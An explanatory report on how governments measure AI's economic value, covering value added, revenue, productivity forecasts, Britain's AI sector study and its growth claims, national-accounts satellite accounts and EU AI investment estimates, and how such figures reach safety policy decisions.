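# How governments estimate AI's economic value, and whether the estimates shape safety policy

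## What a figure for AI's economic value can mean

Governments publish estimates of the economic value of artificial intelligence (AI), and ministers quote them when discussing how far to regulate AI. The estimates cover the size of a national AI industry, the share of economic growth that comes from spending on AI, the output that AI may add in coming years, and what businesses would pay to comply with AI laws.

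AI safety policy consists of the laws, institutions and rules that aim to reduce harm from AI, from everyday misuse to catastrophic failure of the most capable models. Whether economic estimates shape that policy is a separate question from whether the estimates are any good, because a government can act on a careless estimate or overlook a careful one.

### Five quantities under one name

When a minister or a newspaper reports what AI is worth, the figure may be any of five things. It may be AI firms' revenue from sales, or the value those firms add, which is smaller because it excludes what they buy from suppliers. It may be investment, meaning spending on lasting assets such as data centres, chips and software. It may be an estimate of the extra output of people and firms that use AI, most of whom are outside the AI industry. Or it may be a forecast of future output.

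A company that sells a chatbot earns revenue from subscriptions. Its value added is that revenue minus what it spends on rented computing power and other bought-in goods and services. The new data centre its cloud provider is building is investment. The hours an accountant saves by using the chatbot are a gain to a user, and an estimate of how much more accountants will produce in 2035 is a forecast. A figure for AI's economic value could reasonably measure any of these, and there is no reason to expect them to be close in size.

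They also do not move together. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace how AI enters the American national accounts. They find that it appears first as spending, and that productivity gains follow more slowly as firms reorganise their work. A country can therefore have an AI investment boom while users have so far gained very little. Vipin Arora (2026), director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP, describes three broad aspects of measuring AI. Only one of them is its effect on workers, productivity and the economy.

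### Sales, value added and GDP

Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what a firm or sector produces minus the goods and services it buys in to produce it. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything finally produced in a country in a period. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the value added of the country's digital industries, and DSIT's *Economic Estimates* (2026) give the link between the two measures:

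GVA + taxes on products − subsidies on products = GDP

DSIT uses GVA for single industries because no estimates of those taxes and subsidies exist industry by industry.

Revenue doesn't subtract the inputs a company buys, so adding up companies' revenue counts some value twice, once in a supplier's sales and again in its customer's. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2024), a set of slides by three BEA economists, gives an example. A telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service application with AI in it. To make the application, the software firm buys $20 of inputs such as rent and electricity. The software firm and its suppliers have combined sales of $120, but the software firm's price already includes the $20 it paid for inputs. Its value added is therefore $80. The suppliers, who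 in this example buy no inputs themselves, add $20, which brings total value added to $100.

Statisticians can check that answer by adding up final spending or incomes, both of which also give $100. The only final purchase is the telecoms company's $100 investment in software. Workers at the software firm and its suppliers earn $60, and the firms keep $40 as gross operating surplus, which is roughly profit before subtracting wear on equipment.

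In the working paper that followed the slides, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) add two variations. In one, the telecoms company builds the application itself, with $50 of research and $50 of software development. In the other, a software firm pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator, uses it to write a custom program, and sells the program for $100.

| What happens | Sales of all firms, summed | Added to GDP | Value added by the firm selling AI |
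|---|---|---|---|
| A telecoms company buys AI software for $100 | $120 | $100 | $80 |
| The telecoms company builds the software itself | $0 | $100 | No such firm |
| A software firm uses a $25 AI tool to write a $100 program | $125 | $100 | $25 |

GDP rises by $100 in every row. A survey of AI firms' revenue would show $100 in the top row, nothing in the middle one and $25 in the bottom one. Highfill and colleagues warn against treating the $25 that the software firm paid for the code generator as AI's value to that firm. If the tool made the programmers faster, the gain is in the firm's operating surplus, mixed with everything else that affects its profits.

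Measured GDP also depends on the terms of the licence. The BEA economists treat the $25 as an input because the licence is short. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, would extend international accounting rules to AI. Under those rules, a licence can count as an asset if the buyer expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. If the licence met those conditions, the $25 would count as investment and would not be subtracted from the software firm's output. Measured GDP would then be $125, even though the programmers had done the same work.

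Estimates of AI's economic value can count the same spending twice. Carpinelli and colleagues describe how several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have rented much of their computing power from cloud companies. Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts that rented computing twice. Similarly, when a firm builds its own AI system, statisticians could record the cost of the training dataset once as part of the AI and again as a data asset. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommends leaving the dataset's cost out of the value of AI that firms build for their own use.

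Investment figures also need to be corrected for imports, because GDP covers only production inside a country. If an American company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that pays for hardware from abroad, investment rises by $100 and GDP by $30. GVA and GDP are also gross measures, which means they do not deduct the wear on equipment. AI servers become obsolete quickly, and Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to affect net income much less than gross income over a long enough period.

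GDP leaves out the benefit people get from things they use without paying. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares about 15.5 million paying subscribers to ChatGPT's standard service with an estimated 400 million weekly users in the first half of 2025. On those figures, fewer than one user in twenty was paying, and household consumption in the national accounts omits whatever the rest gained. Businesses' gains are hard to see for a different reason, which is that economic statistics can miss changes in how production is organised. Coyle and Poquiz point out that if input-output tables had existed when factories first adopted steam power, they would have recorded rising quantities of steam engines and cotton but not the factory system.

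### Levels, yearly steps and cumulative totals

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It is the usual link between AI use and GDP, because if people produce more in each hour and work as many hours, GDP goes up. Highfill and colleagues cite an experiment in which software developers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 percent faster. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of output relative to labour and capital together, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The two results are compatible because the experiment concerns one task, while Acemoglu's estimate covers a whole economy, in which most hours are spent on other things.

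The phrase "over ten years" also needs care. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and would stay at that size without AI. Now let AI raise output in equal steps until, in year ten, it is 1.5 percent higher than it would have been. There are at least three accurate ways to report this:

- AI adds $15 billion a year by year ten. This is a level: the gap between output with AI and output without it, in one particular year.
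- AI adds $1.5 billion more each year than the year before, or about 0.15 percentage points of growth. This is a yearly step.
- AI adds $82.5 billion over the decade. This is a cumulative total, the sum of the ten yearly gaps ($1.5 billion + $3 billion + … + $15 billion).

The largest of these numbers is 55 times the smallest, though all of them are for the same economy. Readers can't judge whether the £400 billion claim about AI in Britain is right until they know which kind of number it is.

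A forecast can show AI's effect on the level of GDP rising for decades while its boost to yearly growth shrinks. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will make US GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. Dividing each increase by the years it takes gives an average boost to growth of about 0.15 percentage points a year in the first decade, 0.07 in the next twenty years and 0.035 in the twenty after that. The forecast therefore supports both a politician's claim that AI will make the country permanently richer and a critic's claim that the boost to growth will mostly fade.

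A contribution to growth, measured in percentage points, is the part of a growth rate due to one industry or one kind of spending. If GDP grows by 2 percent and AI investment contributes 0.5 points, AI investment accounts for a quarter of the growth, not a quarter of the economy. DSIT publishes GVA both in current prices, which include inflation, and in "real" terms, which do not, and a sector's GVA can rise a lot in current prices without rising in real terms.

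### Why nobody can look the number up

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* begins from the fact that the American national accounts have no line item for AI's economic impact.

Official statistics sort businesses by industry code. Britain's Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) has broad sections that narrow to four-digit classes, such as "web portals", some of which have five-digit subclasses. The current version dates from 2007, and DSIT accepts that it does not accurately identify AI. Companies choose their own code when they incorporate, with little outside checking. The codes for the digital sector also miss digital work in other industries, so an AI team inside a construction firm counts as construction.

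The Office for National Statistics' *UK Standard Industrial Classification of Economic Activities* describes a better classification, finalised in April 2026 but not yet used in the national accounts. It separates general-purpose AI software and AI model development from other software, but only at the five-digit level, and the national accounts will not use it before 2031 at the earliest. Even then, a figure for AI may be hard to extract. To estimate the digital sector, DSIT starts from national accounts data for two-digit divisions and uses a business survey to divide them among four-digit classes. An AI subclass would need a further split under that method. It might also have no European counterpart, because British statisticians use five-digit subclasses to add national detail beneath the classes of the EU system, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Summary of UK SIC26 GSS Consultation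 Proposals at the Class Level* (2026).

North America is no further ahead. Highfill and colleagues note that the American tables of what each industry makes and buys distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade but have no product category for AI alone. The United States, Canada and Mexico share an industry classification, and Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) puts off a review of the data-centre category until after the 2027 Canadian edition.

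So every figure for AI depends on someone's decision about what counts as AI. This is true of the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics*, which draw on studies that find technology companies by searching the web for keywords. It is also true of the satellite account that BEA economists have sketched, which would isolate AI within the national accounts.

### How a figure reaches a decision

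Governments can use a figure for AI's economic value as an input to a formal cost-benefit test, as a target that sets a department's agenda, or as a public justification for a decision ministers have already made.

The formal test is usually an impact assessment, an official document that estimates the costs and benefits of a proposed law or rule. It needs to measure the rule's marginal effect, which is the difference the rule makes compared with not having it. If an AI industry adds $10 billion a year and a safety rule would reduce that by 1 percent, the cost to set against the harm prevented is $100 million. Entering the full $10 billion would overstate the cost a hundredfold. Budget forecasts also use AI figures, although no safety rule is at stake. The US Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, includes faster productivity growth from the spread of generative AI in its GDP projections, so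 changing that assumption changes the projections. An impact assessment can be checked in the same way, by halving the AI figure and seeing whether the recommended option still comes out ahead. If it does, the recommendation did not depend on the figure being that large. If another option comes out ahead, one still has to find out whether ministers had the document before they decided, and whether they followed it.

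Targets influence policy earlier and less visibly. Once a department has the job of making a sector grow, the figure affects which teams get staff and which proposals officials draft. DSIT lists ministers first among the users of its digital-sector statistics, and gives the main use as monitoring the industries' performance to see how policy can be most effective. That is closer to setting an agenda than to weighing a rule. Evidence of this influence would be in departmental plans, budgets and instructions to regulators, and above all in what officials do when the figure falls short. This influence is the hardest to rule out, because a safety bill that nobody drafts leaves few records.

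Policy can also create interest in measuring AI's economic value. Highfill and colleagues say in their slides that one reason to measure AI production is that the federal government had already acted to encourage it, through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and an executive order of 2023.

A figure can serve as public justification for a policy. Coyle argues in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that until people have good evidence of AI's economic effects, they will mostly argue about its dangers and their own fears. Coyle wants better statistics so that businesses and governments can plan, but the argument also shows why a large figure appeals to someone defending a light-touch safety policy. The figure gives the audience something else to think about, whether or not it influenced the decision.

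Dates only partly help to tell these uses apart. A figure calculated after ministers decided cannot have influenced them, but an earlier one may or may not have. How departments respond to revisions is more informative. The British digital-sector estimates of February 2026 came with larger revisions than usual, partly because the ONS had changed how it estimates research and development, and DSIT expects more to follow. When a figure changes this much for technical reasons, a department that relied on it has reason to reconsider its decision, while one that only wanted a figure for a speech can use the new number without changing the policy.

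## How Britain measures its AI sector

The British government puts the gross value added of the country's AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The figure comes from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which Perspective Economics, a Belfast consultancy, produced for DSIT with four partners. Ministers ordered the first of these studies in 2022, and the UK government wanted a method that researchers could repeat every year. Perspective Economics separates dedicated AI companies, whose main revenue comes from AI products or services of their own, from diversified companies, for which AI is one part of a wider business. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* series runs from 2022 to 2025, and its estimates for the first three years are these:

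| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| AI-related jobs | 50,040 | 64,539 | 86,139 |
| Revenue | £10.6bn | £14.2bn | £23.9bn |
| – dedicated companies | £5.2bn | £4.5bn | £4.9bn |
| – diversified companies | £5.4bn | £9.7bn | £19.0bn |
| GVA | £3.7bn | £5.8bn | £11.8bn |

The AI sector's revenue more than doubled in two years and its gross value added (GVA) more than tripled, while the revenue of dedicated AI companies fell slightly. The reported growth therefore depends mostly on how Perspective Economics counts diversified companies.

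### From websites to a list of firms

No industry code for AI exists yet, so the researchers start from what companies publish about themselves. They use language models to search websites, news, social media and official sources for firms that fit an agreed definition of an AI business, and find more in commercial databases and research-grant records. Other software tags each firm with the technologies it seems to develop or apply, and sorts it into one or more of 22 industries. Company accounts supply revenue, staff numbers, profits and pay. When a firm's accounts lack a figure, Perspective Economics estimates it with a model.

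The sector study excludes businesses that only use other people's AI, which adoption surveys cover instead. Perspective Economics acknowledges that the line between using AI and supplying it has become hard to draw. For example, an accountancy firm that drafts letters with a chatbot is an adopter, but it may become a diversified AI company if it sells clients subscriptions to the chatbot under its own brand. One investor told the researchers about "AI washing", describing people in back bedrooms who put together mental health apps with a bit of generative AI.

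The list that results is very mixed. About 37 percent of the firms carry a tag for advising others on deploying AI. Only 3 percent carry the tag for developing large language models, and 1 percent the tag for frontier models, which are the most capable systems. A safety law aimed at frontier developers would leave nearly all of these firms alone, so the GVA of the whole sector is a poor guide to what such a law would cost. (The few firms it did cover could still earn a large share of the revenue. Perspective Economics doesn't break revenue down by tag.)

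A survey and 52 interviews supplement the data. The survey drew 298 replies, equal to about 5 percent of the firms, and the respondents appear to be unusual. About 59 percent said they exported AI products or services. Using foreign offices as a proxy, Perspective Economics estimates only 22 percent of dedicated firms with British headquarters export services. A firm can export without an office abroad, so 22 percent is probably too low, but the gap is wide. The respondents' forecasts are also a weak guide to the sector. In the 2023 survey, 52 percent expected their revenue to grow by at least half within a year, but in 2024 the combined revenue of dedicated companies grew by 9 percent.

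The survey's findings on what holds businesses back bear more directly on safety policy than the £11.8 billion figure does. Among respondents, 53 percent said access to equity investment had held their business back, 24 percent named a shortage of technical skills, and 16 percent named concerns about the clarity of regulation or legislation. In the interviews, one investor asked the government to choose between relaxed and strict regulation and to be honest about its choice.

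### Dividing up a large company

For a dedicated company, Perspective Economics counts all revenue, GVA and staff as AI. For a diversified company it counts a share:

AI revenue = total revenue × (AI staff ÷ all staff)

The number of AI staff is an estimate from web data that glass.ai, one of the partners, collects. GVA follows the same rule.

Suppose an engineering consultancy has 1,000 employees and revenue of £200 million, and the web data suggest that 50 employees work on AI. Those employees are 5 percent of its staff, so the consultancy adds 5 percent of its revenue, or £10 million, to the sector's revenue. If its GVA is £90 million, it adds £4.5 million to the sector's GVA. The calculation is right only if the count of AI staff is accurate and those staff bring in as much revenue per head as everyone else.

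| What is true of the consultancy | AI revenue by the formula | Actual AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 AI staff, who each bring in as much as a colleague | £10m | £10m |
| 50 AI staff, but the web data suggest 100 | £20m | £10m |
| 50 AI staff, who each bring in twice as much as a colleague | £10m | £19m |
| 50 AI staff, who each bring in half as much as a colleague | £10m | £5.1m |

A constant error would have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If the web data doubled the count of AI staff at every company in every year, estimated AI revenue at diversified companies would be twice what it should be, but its growth would be correct. Changes in job descriptions do distort it. If 25 data analysts at the consultancy start calling themselves machine-learning engineers, its estimated AI revenue rises from £10 million to £15 million without any new sales. Cutting other staff has a similar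 effect. If the consultancy dismisses 200 people from other departments and its sales stay the same, the AI share of its staff rises to 6.25 percent and its estimated AI revenue to £12.5 million.

Dividing the published revenue totals by the job totals gives about £160,000 for each employee of a dedicated company and £342,000 for each AI employee of a diversified one. The formula would produce a gap like this even if AI engineers at big companies didn't bring in twice as much, because it credits each AI employee with the company's average revenue per head. A company that resells other firms' goods has a high average for reasons unrelated to AI.

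Resale can't be the whole explanation, because GVA excludes the cost of goods bought in, yet the gap in GVA per head is even wider, at roughly £71,000 against £173,000. Established companies also tend to be more profitable than start-ups, and the formula attributes to their AI staff a proportional share of profits that other departments may have earned.

### Where the growth came from

Diversified companies produced £9.3 billion (96 percent) of the £9.7 billion rise in revenue between 2023 and 2024. From 2022 to 2024, dedicated companies' revenue fell from £5.2 billion to £4.9 billion while their number rose from 1,909 to 3,292, so diversified companies accounted for more than the total increase over those two years.

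The 296 large diversified companies, with at least 250 employees each, account for about £17.9 billion of AI revenue, three quarters of the sector's total. The 4,114 micro firms, with fewer than ten employees each, account for 2 percent. An error in estimating one multinational's AI revenue can therefore change the total noticeably, unlike an error in estimating a start-up's.

The number of large firms doubled in one year, from 159 to 320, and their revenue rose from £11.4 billion to £20.4 billion. Perspective Economics reports that 165 large firms, including Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group, entered the scope of the study, and that 126 of them were in information technology or professional services. It attributes their entry to new AI services and to a change in how companies describe what they sell. It accepts that the increase in diversified companies' revenue "inevitably includes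 an element of product and service relabelling", such as data analytics being renamed AI.

When a company relabels its existing analytics business as AI, the measured AI sector grows but GDP stays the same. The £6 billion rise in the sector's GVA in 2024 therefore cannot be read as £6 billion of extra national output.

How much of the growth is due to changes in the list? Perspective Economics gives a useful check. It found 2,116 companies in the data throughout, and their revenue rose from £9.2 billion in 2022 to £15.4 billion in 2024. The rest of the change follows by subtraction:

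- Companies present throughout added £6.2 billion.
- Companies that joined the list after 2022 added £8.5 billion.
- Companies that left the list took away £1.4 billion.

The reported revenue of Britain's AI sector grew by £13.3 billion, or 125 percent, in two years. Slightly more than half of that increase came from firms joining and leaving the list of companies counted. Among the firms that stayed on the list, revenue grew by 67 percent.

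Even 67 percent may overstate how much AI added to these firms' sales. Some of the firms are diversified, and their AI revenue can rise because more of their employees have AI in their job titles. The figure also covers only firms that stayed in the data. A third of the firms in the 2022 study had left by 2024, and excluding firms that failed tends to make growth look faster.

Data on a smaller group of companies show a similar pattern. Since 2023, Perspective Economics has tracked 25 providers of AI infrastructure, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These were the companies most likely to be earning more from AI in 2024, but their estimated British AI revenue grew by about 30 percent that year, less than half the 68 percent reported for the sector.

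The number of firms needs the same caution. Perspective Economics dates the peak in new registrations to 2023, when about 650 AI companies were set up. The next edition of the study contained 2,149 more firms than the one before. Unless registrations jumped in 2024, most of the additions were older companies that had begun to mention AI or that the software had previously missed. The increase would then be weaker evidence of the "vibrant AI start-up ecosystem" Perspective Economics sees in the figures, although many new firms clearly did start up.

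### Why value added rose even faster

The £23.9 billion revenue figure double-counts what AI companies buy from one another, so the £11.8 billion of gross value added (GVA) is the better headline figure. But GVA has risen surprisingly fast compared with revenue, from 35 percent of revenue in 2022 to 41 percent in 2023 and 49 percent in 2024. Had the ratio stayed at its 2023 level, GVA in 2024 would have been about £9.8 billion, and that year's increase would have been a third smaller.

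Figures for dedicated companies are easier to interpret because they need no apportionment, but the 2024 figures are odd. Revenue rose by £0.4 billion, while GVA rose by £1.0 billion, from £1.2 billion to £2.2 billion. Both can be true only if the companies' spending on bought-in goods and services fell from about £3.3 billion to £2.7 billion. Yet the number of dedicated companies grew by half, and 66 percent of survey respondents reported needing more computing power. Some large firms may have cut their spending sharply, or the modelling may have changed. Perspective Economics doesn't discuss the implied fall in spending in the main report.

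The £2.2 billion is also the study's closest estimate of the value of an AI industry in the everyday sense, meaning companies that exist to sell AI. It is less than a fifth of the headline figure. In the same year, these companies raised £2.9 billion from investors, more than the value they added.

### What can be said for the method

Perspective Economics has good answers to some of these objections. It tightened the criteria for inclusion in the 2024 edition because so many websites now mention AI, which should have limited the number of firms counted. The £11.8 billion figure is also smaller because it excludes firms that use AI but don't sell it, such as a bank that saves millions with it. The figure could easily be too low as an estimate of AI's total value to Britain, even if it overstates what the AI sector produces.

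The basic approach has also stayed the same since 2022, and government studies of the cyber security industry have used it every year since 2018. An imperfect method can still show a trend if it is applied consistently. For these reasons, Perspective Economics considers its headline figures comparable from year to year.

The tools for measuring the sector have changed, although the approach has not. The 2024 edition used better web coverage and stricter criteria. The researchers also added data centres to their definition of AI infrastructure, to support the government's AI Growth Zones, where ministers want more computing capacity built. Stricter criteria would understate growth, while better coverage would overstate it, and nobody has published the size of either effect.

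Perspective Economics seems not to have revised its totals for earlier years to match the 2024 method. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* reported that revenue rose 34 percent and GVA almost 57 percent, and the 2024 edition implies the same changes. Running the 2024 software on archived websites from 2022 would show how much of the growth came from better searching.

The study's totals also do not have to agree with the national accounts. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* outlines a different kind of estimate that would have to agree with them. Still, Perspective Economics published the figures for the 2,116 constant firms and acknowledged the relabelling. Outsiders could not have broken down the headline figure without those disclosures.

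### "150 times faster"

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, wrote the foreword to the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. In the text reproduced in Ulster University's repository, she cites the £11.8 billion figure and claims that the sector had grown "150 times faster" than the whole economy since 2022. Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* includes the same claim and describes the study's definition of an AI company as "capacious".

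The foreword on the UK government's website omits this sentence but includes the ones before and after it. The government lists no updates to the study's page since publication on 3 September 2025, so it is unclear whether officials deleted the sentence later or issued two versions from the start.

Clark did not show the calculation, but some of it can be reconstructed. The sector's GVA rose by 219 percent between 2022 and 2024. For that to be 150 times the economy's growth, the economy must have grown by about 1.5 percent in those two years. Perspective Economics reports that the whole economy's GVA grew by 4.6 percent in 2024 alone, in current prices. So Clark's figure for the economy was probably adjusted for inflation, while the 219 percent for the AI sector was not.

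That is a mistake, but the corrected ratio depends heavily on whether inflation is included in both growth figures or removed from both. If the whole economy grew by 4.6 percent in each year with inflation included, it grew by 9.4 percent in total, and the AI sector grew about 23 times as fast. Prices rose faster in 2023 than in 2024, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower. With inflation removed from both figures, using the same assumption and economy-wide prices, the sector grew by about 196 percent and the economy by 1.5 percent, a ratio of about 130, which is close to Clark's.

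| Growth compared | AI | Whole economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector GVA with inflation, economy without, 2022–24 | 219% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Both without inflation, 2022–24 | 196% | 1.5% | about 130 |
| Both with inflation, 2022–24 | 219% | 9.4% | 23 |
| Revenue of the 2,116 constant firms, 2022–24 | 67% | 9.4% | 7 |
| Revenue of dedicated companies, 2023–24 | 9% | 4.6% | 2 |

The revenue rows are rougher than the others, because they compare sales with the economy's GVA. The main problem with the claim is that it divides by a growth rate close to zero, which gives a huge number whatever the numerator. If the economy had grown by 0.1 percent, the same AI sector would have grown more than 2,000 times faster than the economy. It would have been clearer to write that the sector's reported GVA had tripled, from a small base, while the economy barely grew after inflation.

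DSIT's press office made a different mistake on the day the study came out. Its press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, credited the £11.8 billion to "British AI companies alone". The total includes the British operations of foreign companies, and Perspective Economics names Amazon, IBM and Meta among the firms that added most to estimated revenue and employment. About 16 percent of the firms in the study are headquartered abroad, though their output in Britain does belong in a figure for the British economy.

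By January 2026 ministers were using a smaller multiple. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) said as technology secretary that the AI sector had grown 23 times faster than the economy "last year". She gave no source, but the number is close to the study's ratio for 2024, when the sector's GVA rose by 103 percent and the economy's by 4.6 percent, both in current prices. If she used those figures, she compared growth rates on the same price basis, but they were for 2024 rather than 2025, and the 103 percent still included the relabelled revenue and the newly counted firms.

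## What statistical offices can count

Perspective Economics built its £11.8 billion estimate for the British AI sector from a list of firms. National statisticians instead start with a total for the whole economy, which they have already checked against spending and incomes, and look for the part of it that is AI. The result is a satellite account, which the ONS calls a "thematic account". Because it has to agree with the national accounts, its figure for AI software can't exceed the figure for all software, and it can't count one firm's sale to another twice.

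Neither Britain nor the United States has a finished account of this kind for AI, and the reasons are mostly practical.

### How a satellite account works

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has already built satellite accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. By its estimates, the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10 percent. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, set out three steps:

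1. Choose the relevant product categories from the supply and use tables, which record what each industry makes and who buys it.
2. Estimate what share of each category belongs to the subject.
3. Use the tables to trace that share back to the industries that produced it, which gives their value added, jobs and pay.

If American firms produce $400 billion of packaged software and statisticians decide that 10 percent of it is AI, AI software output is $40 billion. If software publishers' value added is 70 percent of their output, AI software adds $28 billion to GDP. If the statisticians chose 15 percent instead, the figure would be $42 billion. The tables supply the $400 billion and the 70 percent, but statisticians have to get the AI share from another source.

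### The missing AI share

Highfill and colleagues expect an AI account to draw mainly on the manufacturing industry for chips, the information industry for software, and the professional services industry for research and computing services. In all three, the product categories mix AI with non-AI products.

American trade data don't separate AI chips from other chips, even though they have dozens of semiconductor categories. A private firm, IDC, sells revenue data for AI hardware and software, but the Bureau might not be able to afford it. Statisticians could use the accounts of chip companies such as Nvidia, but they would have to subtract what those companies make abroad.

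For software, Highfill and colleagues suggest counting staff in jobs related to AI, such as data scientists, software testers and database architects. These people also do work unrelated to AI, so the economists would use the data for trends or as a check on other estimates. The approach resembles the British sector study's formula for large companies, and a change in job titles would distort both. For research, the National Science Foundation asked companies about AI in 2019, and 2,590 reported spending on it. It has not asked consistently since.

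Prices are a separate difficulty because no government agency collects them specifically for AI products. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers this year and $100 next year, but the new servers do twice as much work. If statisticians use a price index that captures the improvement, measured prices halve and real investment doubles. If they use a broader index in which computer prices fall by 5 percent, real investment rises by only about 5 percent. Highfill and colleagues accept that the effect on measured growth could be substantial, especially for chips and servers.

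Statistical offices also have to choose whether to count the construction of data centres as part of the AI economy, and better data would not settle that choice. The BEA economists think one could argue for including it. Doing so would make the measured AI economy much larger in a country in the middle of a building boom. New government surveys could fill many of the gaps in the data, but they would take years to set up.

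### The British plan

The ONS's planned AI thematic account is meant to track AI-related investment, production and use, and to help assess the role of infrastructure such as data centres. The ONS last revised the plan on 21 September 2026. It has identified several product categories relevant to AI and explained why it chose each. It accepts that it cannot yet fully isolate AI's impact on the economy because its statistics aren't detailed enough.

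Residency and economic ownership, two of the problems the ONS lists, are unusually difficult for AI. GDP covers production by businesses resident in the country, and an asset's economic owner is whoever bears its risks and rewards. Suppose an American developer employs researchers in London through a British subsidiary, and British firms pay £100 to use the resulting model. If the subsidiary is the model's economic owner, the £100 is British output. If the American parent is the owner, the £100 is an import, and the subsidiary's output is only what it charges the parent for research, say £30. Leaving aside bought-in inputs, British GDP is £70 lower in the second case, even though the researchers, their work and the customers are the same.

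Ownership matters for buildings too. Experimental ONS figures put investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* points out that this total excludes spending by property companies that own data centres, because statisticians classify those companies under real estate. The figures also leave out cooling systems, power equipment and server racks.

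The shortage of detail already affects how people read Britain's growth figures. Real business investment grew by 3.7 percent a year in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.5 percent a year in the previous two years. Allas (2026) concludes in *AI and growth* that official data suggest but do not confirm that AI played a role in the recovery. An ONS spokesperson quoted in The Star's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) attributed one strong investment reading to computer hardware and government spending on weapons systems. Some of the hardware was probably for AI, but the category covers any computer.

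### What the new international rules change

Countries calculate GDP under a shared set of rules, the System of National Accounts. Britain still follows the 2008 version, which does not mention AI. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025 that includes AI as an intellectual property product, the class of assets that covers software and research.

The guidance behind the change, from the Inter-secretariat Working Group, would create an asset class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems", with a separate line for AI. It would move databases out of software and group them with data. A company's recurring payments for data services that its AI needs would count as running costs instead of investment. The guidance also recommends giving AI its own groups in the next international product classification, which would help with the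 step where the BEA economists are stuck.

Giving AI its own line won't add much to GDP, because the 2008 rules already count software and research as investment. Counting data as an asset will have a bigger effect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists data first among the assets that the 2025 rules add. When countries begin to record it, their measured investment and GDP will rise even if nobody produces anything extra.

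Coyle and Poquiz note that valuation remains hard. When a firm builds software for its own use, statisticians value it at what it cost plus a mark-up. A model that cost £10 million to build therefore enters the accounts at a little over £10 million, however much or little it later earns. In the OECD working paper *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) expect this rule to make official figures for AI conservative. They also expect the first national estimates under the new rules by 2029 or 2030 at the latest.

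### Multiplying investment by an AI share

Fonteneau and colleagues did not wait for those estimates. They took existing figures for ordinary investment in each EU country and multiplied them by "AI intensity coefficients":

AI investment = ordinary investment × AI intensity coefficient

For computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, the coefficient is the number of a country's AI patents divided by its patents in information and communications technology (ICT). If the ratio is 0.2, a fifth of the country's software investment counts as AI. Fonteneau and colleagues assume that patents show what is on offer and that what a country buys resembles it. Their estimate for all 27 EU countries in 2023 is €257 billion, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion.

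The coefficients give strange results in some countries. Lithuania's is 1.333, which is possible because AI patents and ICT patents are defined separately. Its estimated AI investment in software and databases is €1.74 billion. Dividing by the coefficient gives total investment in software and databases of about €1.3 billion, which is less than the AI part alone. Four AI patents and three ICT patents would produce that ratio, and the real counts in a country of Lithuania's size may not be much higher.

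The method has the opposite problem in Romania, where it records no investment in AI software or hardware because the country had no AI patents in the data. Yet Romanian firms can buy AI software that others patented, as most of the world does.

To test the method, Fonteneau and colleagues averaged the patent ratio with other measures, such as the share of ICT specialists who work on AI:

| AI investment in 2023 | Original coefficients | Averaged coefficients | Change |
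|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | €3.8bn | €6.7bn | +77% |
| Lithuania | €3.9bn | €2.5bn | −36% |
| France | €44.1bn | €36.7bn | −17% |
| Germany | €59.2bn | €61.8bn | +4% |
| EU total | €257.0bn | €241.6bn | −6% |

The EU total changes by only 6 percent, but the test does not vary the largest item, ICT specialists' pay, which contributes €101 billion, or 39 percent of the total, in both versions. The coefficient for this item is meant to be the share of ICT specialists who work on AI. No country-level count exists, so Fonteneau and colleagues used the number of university places on courses with AI content. By this measure, 57 percent of Romania's ICT specialists work on AI, yet the same method puts purchases of AI software there at zero.

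Much of that pay would not count as investment in the national accounts either. National accountants include only pay for building software the firm will keep, and they already record it under software. Adding all of the pay to software investment therefore risks counting some programmers' work twice. Without the pay, the EU total would be about €156 billion.

Two reasonable-looking methods can give very different estimates. An earlier estimate by AI Watch, a project of the European Commission's research centre, put EU investment in AI in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. The method used by Fonteneau and colleagues gives about €27 billion for AI software and databases alone in 2019, a figure worked back from the growth they report. The methods differ partly by design, because AI Watch wanted to include whatever helps firms adopt AI, even spending on brands and reorganisation.

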